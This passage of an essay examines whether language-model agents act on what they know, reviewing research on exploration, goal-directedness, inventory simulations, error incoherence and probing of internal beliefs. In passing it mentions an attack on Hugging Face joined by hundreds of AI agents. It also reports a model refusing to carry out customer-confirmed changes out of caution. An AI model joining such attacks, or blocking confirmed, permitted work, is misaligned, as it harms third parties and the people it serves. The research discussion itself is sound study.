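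UCB = r + √(1/n).

A button that has averaged 0.54 over four presses scores 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04, and one that has averaged 1.13 over three presses scores 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71. An untried button has an infinite score, so UCB presses every button once before it repeats any.

Schmied and colleagues counted the model's reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. Over 64 tasks, the reasoning was correct in 87% of steps according to the main text, or 89% according to an appendix. When the reasoning was correct, the model pressed the button with the highest score 21% of the time. It made the greedy choice, the best-scoring button among those it had already tried, 58% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% for greedy choices, possibly because the percentages are of different totals. If 58% is a share of all steps, greedy choices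 make up 58/87, or about two thirds, of the steps with correct reasoning. With any of these figures, the model made the greedy choice about three times as often as it pressed the button with the highest score overall.

The researchers counted a choice as greedy only if it wasn't also optimal. That can happen only when the model has never pressed the button with the highest score, so every choice counted as greedy was a failure to try a new button. When the researchers made Gemma2 27B try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB.

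If the model's goal was to follow its instructions, the greedy choices look like breaches of the principle, because it had worked out which button the method required and could have pressed it. If its goal was to earn the most reward, they are harder to classify, because pressing an untried button is a gamble and the principle doesn't cover gambles. A competing goal of getting a good reward on the next press would also explain the greedy choices, since it would favor a familiar button.

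Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of Gemma2 by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the reasoning and actions that earn more reward. Both versions earned more reward after training, and the smallest tried about 12 percentage points more of the available buttons. Adding a reward for pressing a new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The added reward gave the models no new facts about the buttons, which suggests that part of the problem lay in what their earlier training had led them to pursue. But the researchers reported the written-reasoning test only for the 27B model, which they hadn't trained this way, so the improvement in exploration is indirect evidence that training narrows the gap. They expect their findings to hold for larger models, which they didn't test.

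*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in agents that answer questions about scientific papers. An agent may correctly conclude that the answer is in another section but then repeat the same search. *PaperGuide* trains small models to write a plan before acting, and rewards the plan separately from the answer. This made the agents more efficient, but possibly because they knew more about what to do, rather than because they acted more reliably on what they knew.

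### Skills that models leave unused

Experimenters can also measure what a model knows how to do by giving it part of a job as its only task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its capabilities for the goal in its instructions. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness makes no allowance for ability, so a system that tries hard and fails gets a low score. Everitt and colleagues compare each model with what that same model could have achieved:

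goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R_c is the result the model would get if it used its capabilities fully.

In one task, the model has three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, the standard deviation is 1 cm for a single reading and 0.2 cm for the average of 25 readings.

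To estimate R_c, the researchers first ask the model only to measure the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower. In each attempt, the simulation adds errors from that record to the true heights, picks the two blocks that seem tallest, and calculates how tall the tower would really be. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17.4 cm and the model's own towers 16.8 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1, because its errors also lower R_c.

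Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. On the tower task they seemed to fall slightly below 1, the score for full goal-directedness, but the difference was too small to be certain. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the researchers ruled out the longer text as the explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

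Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to breaching Newell's principle, because it stated what would help and had shown that it could do it. But developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues point out that such goals could conflict with careful measuring. One of their experiments gives this explanation some support. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, though neither instruction contained any information about blocks. The encouragement closed only part of the gap, so either the competing goal persisted or something else was also wrong.

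A model could also score lower because it didn't know how to combine the steps. The models' written reasoning showed that they nearly always had the right general approach. But in three of the four main tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best.

The calculation does separate weak effort from weak ability in some cases. In one task, a model had to plan two towers of similar height and then build them while random disruptions changed some of its moves. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the only task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to do the planning. All these results come from models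 that don't reason at length before answering. The researchers also tried models that do, but those often invented the environment's responses.

### Twenty-six weeks of restocking

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) gave models a much longer job, restocking an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Each week the model receives stock and sales figures, along with noisy signs of six things it can't observe directly: demand, the supplier's condition, the freight market, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. It has to write an assessment of the situation before it can order. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes at least three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one week, and every unit of unmet demand costs $20.

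Deb and Krishnan measure what a model knows from these weekly explanations. They have a second language model list the problems each explanation names, then compare the list with what was really happening. They measure what the model does by its total cost, which they place on a scale between two reference policies.

The lower reference policy ignores all the symptoms. Each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including units already on their way, up to a fixed target:

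S = μL + zσ√L = 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units.

Here μ is the average weekly demand, σ is how much demand varies, L is the number of weeks an order has to cover, and z is a safety factor based on the cost of running out.

The upper reference policy receives the same observations as the models. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden state, samples about 200 possible futures, and takes the action from a short list that is cheapest on average. Its one advantage over the models is that it has the true probabilities behind the simulation. For example, it knows that a congested port has an 85% chance of staying congested for another week, up to a limit of eight weeks, while the models have only a general description in words. A model's skill score is

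skill = (C_lower − C_model) / (C_lower − C_upper),

where each C is a total cost. In one run, the lower reference policy cost $9,101, the upper one $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so the model's skill was 562/2,169 = 0.26.

Four models each played the same 50 seeds, which are fixed sequences of hidden events. The third column of this table gives the share of weeks in which a model correctly named a current problem but still ran out of stock.

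| Model | Hidden failures detected | Stockouts in diagnosed weeks | Mean skill | Seeds where it beat the lower policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 26% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 34% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 24% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 26% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually in the week the problems began. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro noticed them slightly sooner than the other two, yet on average did worse than a rule that doesn't use symptoms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median skill was 0.15, but its mean was low, partly because its worst runs were very expensive.

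The stockout figures are weaker evidence of a gap between knowledge and action than they look. Every model ran out of stock more often in the bad weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed, probably because the worst problems are the easiest to notice. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier, before there was any problem to notice.

The models' explanations show more clearly what went wrong. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested and cut back its orders by sea. It later ran out of stock but refused to order more because it already had 104 units on the way, many of them delayed by the congestion it had reported. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure, but fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about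 20 a week.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on their beliefs. Their evidence supports this if "beliefs" means diagnoses, but a model can diagnose a problem without knowing what to do about it. Claude Sonnet 5 knew that the port was congested but seems not to have worked out that the units on their way would arrive too late. The upper reference policy also has probabilities that the models lack, and whether to keep ordering through a blockage depends on how long blockages last. If researchers gave the models the same probabilities and their skill rose sharply, a lack of knowledge would explain much of the gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's spending could also come from a competing goal, since that spending would suit a manager who minded empty shelves more than high costs.

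### Consistent mistakes and noise

Deb and Krishnan ran each model only once on each seed, so their results don't show whether a model would make the same mistake again. One false belief or unexpected goal can often explain a repeated mistake, but not mistakes that are different every time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave a model the same problem at least 30 times. They divide its error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average:

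error = bias² + variance.

A model's error-incoherence is its variance divided by its total error, which is bias² plus variance. Suppose a robot is due to deliver a parcel at exactly noon. If it arrives at 12:10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, its bias² is 100 and its variance is 25, so its error-incoherence is 25/125 = 0.2. If it arrives at 12:01 on average with the same standard deviation, its bias² is 1 and its error-incoherence rises to 25/26 = 0.96, even though it is much more punctual.

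Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their mistakes than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and possibly less so, on the hardest. The researchers infer that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

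Two posts dispute this. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that error-incoherence is only a share of the error, so a model that rarely errs can score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. The score therefore doesn't show whether a system has a goal.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the hot mess paper's main experiment doesn't settle its conclusion. The experiment groups questions by how long models reason about them, and models reason longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question, which removes the difference in difficulty. The long attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate. But an attempt may become long because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a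 larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, so length alone probably isn't the cause.

Bias also doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has probably learned some chemistry wrongly, and the principle describes it well as an agent whose goal is to answer correctly. Variance is just as ambiguous, because a model can pursue the same goal in every attempt at a hard problem but succeed only sometimes. The results therefore measure how predictable a model's failures are more than whether it acts on its knowledge.

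Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion to training that rewards the right thing. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. The attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents joined, would be hard to explain as random error.

### Facts that settle the action

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested newer models and made the most careful attempt to separate the possible causes of a gap between knowing and acting. They mainly studied models that score a list of possible actions in a single pass without writing any reasoning, but they also included GPT-6.1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They used 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service and other tasks. In each situation, they asked a model what to do next and separately asked it factual questions,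 such as whether the last action had worked. A model passed the knowledge test if it answered all the factual questions correctly, and the action test if it chose one of the correct actions.

GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly in 94% of situations and chose a correct action in 88%. It chose wrongly in about 10% of the situations where it had all the facts right and in 30% of those where it had at least one wrong, so what it knew was strongly linked to what it did. When it chose a wrong action, it had the facts right 85% of the time, but this figure is less informative because a model that nearly always has the facts right will make most of its mistakes with the facts right, whatever the cause.

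Some of these actions were also wrongly counted as errors. The researchers searched ahead in three of the simulators to find every optimal action. Of the actions marked wrong that GPT-6.1 took when it had the facts right, 34% were optimal in the household simulator, 64% in a grid world and 96% in a cooking game.

An agent can also have every measured fact right and still lack one that it needs. Li and colleagues give a test for this that doesn't depend on any model. Let S be a group of situations in which all the factual questions have the same correct answers, and let G(s) be the set of correct actions in situation s. The facts can settle what to do only if at least one action is correct in every situation in the group:

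⋂_{s ∈ S} G(s) ≠ ∅.

The facts about wet floors fail this test for the office robot, because the right route also depends on where the parcel is going. If the robot knows which floors are wet and still takes the wrong route, it may have the wrong destination.

Li and colleagues then constructed 1,200 situations that pass the test. Each has four rules in order, a default action, and a history that establishes eight facts, of which only four matter. The model has to apply the first rule whose condition is true. JEV, one of the fast models, almost always answered questions about the relevant facts correctly. Given just a list of the facts, it chose the right action every time, but given the history, it did so only 79% of the time. When the researchers added JEV's answers to the history, its accuracy rose to 97%.

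JEV could find the facts and apply the rules, but it often failed when it had to do both in one pass. If we assume logical closure, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, these mistakes violate the principle of rationality. Newell would have called them failures to access knowledge. JEV did better when it was shown its own answers, which supports his view.

GPT-6.1, which had time to reason, was right 93% of the time when given the history and every time when given the list of facts. It made 86 mistakes across the 1,200 situations. In 26 of them, or about 2% of situations, it had all four relevant facts right, which makes these cases good candidates for breaches of the principle by a recent reasoning model. Most of the other mistakes came from misreading the history. Because the candidate breaches are rare, the principle is a good approximation for GPT-6.1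 in short problems with explicit rules, though not necessarily over 26 weeks of orders.

Other results in the same study fit the remaining explanations better. In the household simulator, JEV gained about 5 percentage points when given the facts relevant to the decision, and 16 when told the next step to aim for, such as fetching an object or heating it. Much of its trouble there came from a lack of knowledge about what to do.

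In customer service, GPT-6.1 did worse than several fast models because it was more cautious. When the correct action was to use a tool, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed, it wrote back to the customer instead in 17% of cases and checked the records again in another 5%. These count as mistakes in the scoring, but they would make sense for an agent that also had the goal of avoiding unwanted changes. To test whether the model has this goal, an experimenter could tell it that any change is easy to reverse and see whether it stops asking.

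Li and colleagues also edited single entries in customer records so that company policy required a different action. Four of the fast models answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of the matched cases. The failures to change may breach Newell's principle, but the researchers didn't show that the factual questions in these cases covered everything the decision required.

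GPT-6.1 answered each factual question in a separate call. A correct answer shows that it could extract the fact from the history, but it may not have done so when it chose the action. Measurements inside the network can help determine whether it did, and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents often represent relevant information more reliably than they act on it.

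## Whether knowledge found inside a model explains its actions

Researchers can also look inside a model to find out what it knew when it acted. With the office robot, an engineer would check whether the route planner had read the record of wet floors. Newell expected to find structures like that record at the symbol level, directly below the knowledge level. But nobody writes such structures into a neural network. It consists of weights, which training adjusts, and activations, the numbers it computes from each input.

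### Whether a neural network has a symbol level

Newell thought that a system made of neurons could also process symbols. *Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (2024) describes his later scheme for the brain, in which neural circuits work in about a hundredth of a second, and symbols and choices belong to a separate band above them. A trained network could have a similar arrangement, with symbol-like processing built out of weights and activations.

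A language model reads and writes words, which are symbols. But *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) points out that inside the model, the meanings of these words are activation patterns spread over many artificial neurons. A conventional program reserves a memory address for a variable such as "destination" and can store any room number there. Whether neural networks can link variables to values in this way has been a central dispute between supporters of symbolic and neural theories of the mind, according to *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025).

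Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something close to such variables in Llama3-70B, a model with public weights. They gave it two complete examples of a pattern and one unfinished example, such as "cup dog cup, tree pen tree, lamp sky", where the answer is "lamp". They chose the words at random so that the model couldn't rely on familiar associations. It was right 95% of the time. It seemed to work in three stages. Some components in the early layers registered each word's role in the pattern, some in the middle layers predicted which role came next, and some in the late layers retrieved the word with that role.

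To test this account, Yang and colleagues ran the model on pairs of sequences in which the same word had different roles, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying activations from the early or middle components moved the answer towards the pattern of the sequence they came from. This is good evidence that the model handles a role separately from the word that fills it, as a program handles a variable separately from its value. But the evidence comes from one simple task, whereas Newell's symbol level is a general system that can store and process any expression.

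If a network has no symbol level, Newell's definition of knowledge still applies, because an observer can ascribe knowledge without any theory of the machinery. But Newell can no longer reduce the knowledge level to the symbol level, which was supposed to show that the knowledge level is real, or use the symbol level to explain the principle's failures. Without another theory to explain them, calling these failures approximations really is a "general purpose dodge".

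### Knowledge without symbols

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes a replacement based on the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, and has explicit knowledge of the rule if it stores and consults a statement of it. It has tacit knowledge, which is intermediate between these, if it stores no statement but a single internal structure produces its behaviour in all the cases the rule covers.

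Suppose a network correctly completes many sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is. It may have memorised each sentence separately, or it may process all of them through one shared structure. An observer who sees only the answers can't tell which, but an experimenter can find out by altering the network. Changing a memorised link affects one sentence, while changing a shared structure affects them all.

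Budding's main evidence is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. After one such edit, the model said the tower was in Berlin and also mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Davies had doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, because their internal pattern for a word changes with its context. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar enough for the network to process them in the same way. Some models seem to meet this condition, but Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

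This account preserves most of what Newell needed from the symbol level, since it requires a structure that holds the knowledge and affects behaviour, whatever the structure is made of. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly places a model's representations and algorithms at a middle level, between the problem the model solves and the weights and units that carry them out, and does not require the representations to be symbols.

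### What a probe can and can't show

Researchers usually look for information in a network with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations. To find out whether a model registers a wet lobby, they could record its activations on a thousand descriptions of the building. They would train the probe to tell from the activations which descriptions had a wet lobby, then test it on new descriptions. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about whether the lobby is wet.

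A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. A security camera's recording of a puddle has no effect on a robot whose route planner never reads the recording. The probe may also do part of the computation itself. If the activations encode only a floor plan, a powerful enough probe could learn to find the shortest route even if the model never did. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing, because the network may hold it in a form that this probe can't read.

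Under Newell's stricter test, information counts as knowledge only if it helps to select the action. This distinguishes information an agent uses from information it merely holds. But if the information must affect the current action, an agent can never fail to act on its knowledge, and the principle is circular again. To test the principle, researchers need a case where the agent ignores information that it can use and does use in similar situations.

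### Separating ignorance from a bad choice

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) combines probes with a measure of how well an agent's actions fit its beliefs. The agent is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights. It moves one square at a time through a 9 × 9 grid of text characters, where it has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step it receives the whole grid, writes out its reasoning and then chooses up, down, left or right. The researchers analysed 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose before reasoning.

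The researchers trained separate probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes' combined outputs gave a probability for every possible state s of the grid, and the researchers treated these probabilities as the agent's belief. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate, from the agent's choices, how much it valued each state.

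Let Q(s, b) be the value of the state that action b leads to from s, and let E be the average over the agent's belief about s. If the agent takes action a, the belief-action gap is

R = max_b E[Q(s, b)] − E[Q(s, a)].

This is how much worse a is than the best action given what the agent believes. The value of perfect information is

I = E[max_b Q(s, b)] − max_b E[Q(s, b)],

which is how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before choosing. The sum R + I is the expected regret, the average shortfall compared with an agent that knows the state and always chooses best.

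Suppose the office robot has a parcel for someone who is in the east office with probability 0.6 and in the west office with probability 0.4. Reaching the right office is worth 1 and reaching the wrong one is worth 0.

| Choice | Recipient in east office | Recipient in west office | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go east | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Go west | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Find out, then go | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

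If the robot goes west, R = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and I = 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so its expected regret is 0.6. Going east would make R zero and leave an expected regret of 0.4, all of it due to not knowing where the recipient is. Only R counts against the robot's rationality. Strictly, R measures a breach of the expected-value version of the principle, since the robot doesn't know that either route *will* lead to the recipient.

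### What changed when the model reasoned

Reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its decoded beliefs. The right half of this table covers 762 decisions in states held out of the probes' training.

| Average | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | Held-out states, before | Held-out states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
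| Value of information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

The decoded beliefs became less precise at the same time. In the held-out states, the probe identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. Its top prediction was within one step of the true square 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Accuracy for the key and the door fell from 100% to about 89%.

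The model didn't necessarily forget where it was. The researchers read the second set of activations from the last few words of its reasoning, where it may mainly encode its next move. The grid was still in its input, and a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can use earlier text. The same information may therefore have been available to the model somewhere the probe didn't examine.

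In 1,276 decisions from 95 runs, the researchers also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose an action. Its preferred action changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the text. In a smaller set of decisions, they also asked the model at each point about the neighbouring walls, the key and the door. Its preferred action changed 682 times, but an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. Most of the changes therefore didn't come from learning or losing one of these facts, though they could have come from working out a route, which the questions didn't cover.

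### Changing the text and changing the activations

The researchers then tried to change the model's choice directly by taking the start of its reasoning about one situation and attaching it to the description of another that had led to a different action. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the described situation.

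A single sentence could have nearly as much influence. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a claim that the model's second choice was correct. If the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, it always switched to its second choice. At 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence of similar form changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them over a stretch of up to 12 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) from which they could predict quite well how settled the model's choice was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations in one layer over that stretch with those from another decision produced the intended action at most 20.8%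 of the time.

Activations can indicate how settled a choice is without determining which choice the model makes, so this result doesn't show that the model ignored its information about the grid. The researchers limit their conclusion to the layers and edits they tried.

The text experiments suggest that a reasoning model has something like a symbol level in its own writing. The words hold information, and the model reads them when it selects an action. But the added sentence recommended a move, so the model may have followed it as advice. A better test of the principle would be to insert a false statement, such as that there is a wall to the agent's left, and check whether the agent took the best route around the supposed wall. If it did, the model would be combining the statement with its goal, as Newell's agent does.

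### Where the measure is circular

The main weakness of the belief-action gap is that its values are fitted to the agent's own actions. If the probes identify the state with certainty, R is positive only when the agent chooses an action that the fitted values don't rank highest. A more flexible value model could fit more of the actions, and R would shrink without any change in the agent. Newell's observer can make a breach of the principle disappear in the same way, by ascribing a goal that better fits the agent's actions.

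The value model also fits poorly. On held-out states, it predicts 29.2% of the actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random choice among the four actions. R therefore probably reflects some error in the estimated values. The researchers fitted the values separately in the two conditions, so the fall in R could come partly from a better fit or from a difference in scale between the two sets of values.

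As a check, the researchers replaced the model's actions with those of a planner that always finds the shortest route. In a separate grid with four rooms, this raised the value model's accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. They conclude that the activations contain a clearer ranking of good moves than the model's behaviour shows. But the planner's choices follow a regular pattern, and the value model may have learned that pattern itself, even if the activations only identify the squares.

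The researchers measured the gap in only one small model and one grid layout, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about larger agents. The method would be more convincing if it used values the researchers had fixed in advance, such as the number of steps left to the goal.

### Mistakes that fit a mistaken map

In February, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had judged the same model against a fixed goal in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, then used probes to reconstruct its map of the grid. In 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of the squares and a small neural network identified 75.7%. The decoded maps showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, but often missed walls. As in the October study, the information was harder to read after the model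 reasoned, with the maps' accuracy falling from 75% to 60%.

Arghal and colleagues worked out the shortest route on each decoded map and compared it with what the agent did. On average, 82.5% of the agent's actions were optimal on the decoded map. Of the actions that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. An agent that makes one of these mistakes may be following Newell's principle but acting on a false belief, like a robot that drives to a locked corridor because it believes the corridor is open.

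That share may be too high. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a map with random errors would make some bad moves look good. Comparing the results with those from randomly altered maps would show how many of the mistakes the decoded maps explain beyond chance. The real grid explained about 87% of the agent's actions, slightly more than the decoded maps did, which suggests that the agent had information that the probe did not recover. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the maps explained more of the agent's actions, but each action also had more chances to count as optimal.

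Some mistakes seem to come from a competing goal. In one set of grids, the researchers left a key but removed the door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, those moves may not violate the principle, even if the agent's map was perfect.

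Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to read the agent's next ten moves. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5% after. For sequences of five moves or more, it did better before the agent reasoned, though even then it got all five of the first moves right only 7.3% of the time. Larger probes didn't consistently do better, which is some evidence that the probe was reading plans rather than solving the maze itself.

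Their attempts to change the agent's actions had a result similar to the October study's. They copied activations from a version of the grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else and a different move was best. Copying one layer's activations never changed the action in 456 attempts, while copying every layer's at once always did. The information that guides the agent is probably spread across layers, so an edit to one layer leaves the rest intact.

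### What internal evidence adds

Evidence from inside a model lets an observer ascribe knowledge without relying on the action that the knowledge is supposed to explain. The observer can then distinguish an agent that makes a wrong move because its map is wrong from one that makes the same move despite having the right map. Newell's definition alone doesn't allow this distinction. The evidence is strongest when researchers change the information inside the model as well as read it, because reading alone doesn't show whether the agent's choices depend on it.

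But this evidence doesn't replace the knowledge-level description. A decoded map predicts movement only once someone adds a goal and assumes the agent will act on both. Arghal and colleagues make that assumption when they calculate the best route on the map, and it is built into R, which compares each action with the best one available. The observer also has to decide what to look for. The researchers probed for position, keys and doors because an agent needs those facts for the task. Newell expected the two levels to depend on each other in this way, and wrote that knowledge needs a symbol-level representation "to make a viable view".

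Neither study establishes a clear breach of the principle, but the October study describes three decisions that come close. In each, the model wasted a step by moving into a wall, although it answered correctly that the way was blocked when the researchers asked. It gave that answer in a separate run, so it may not have used the information when it chose its move. The researchers could test this by repeating each decision many times with and without the wall, keeping the rest of the grid the same. If the model usually moved that way only when the wall was gone, it could clearly use the information, and its occasional moves into the wall would be good candidates for real breaches.
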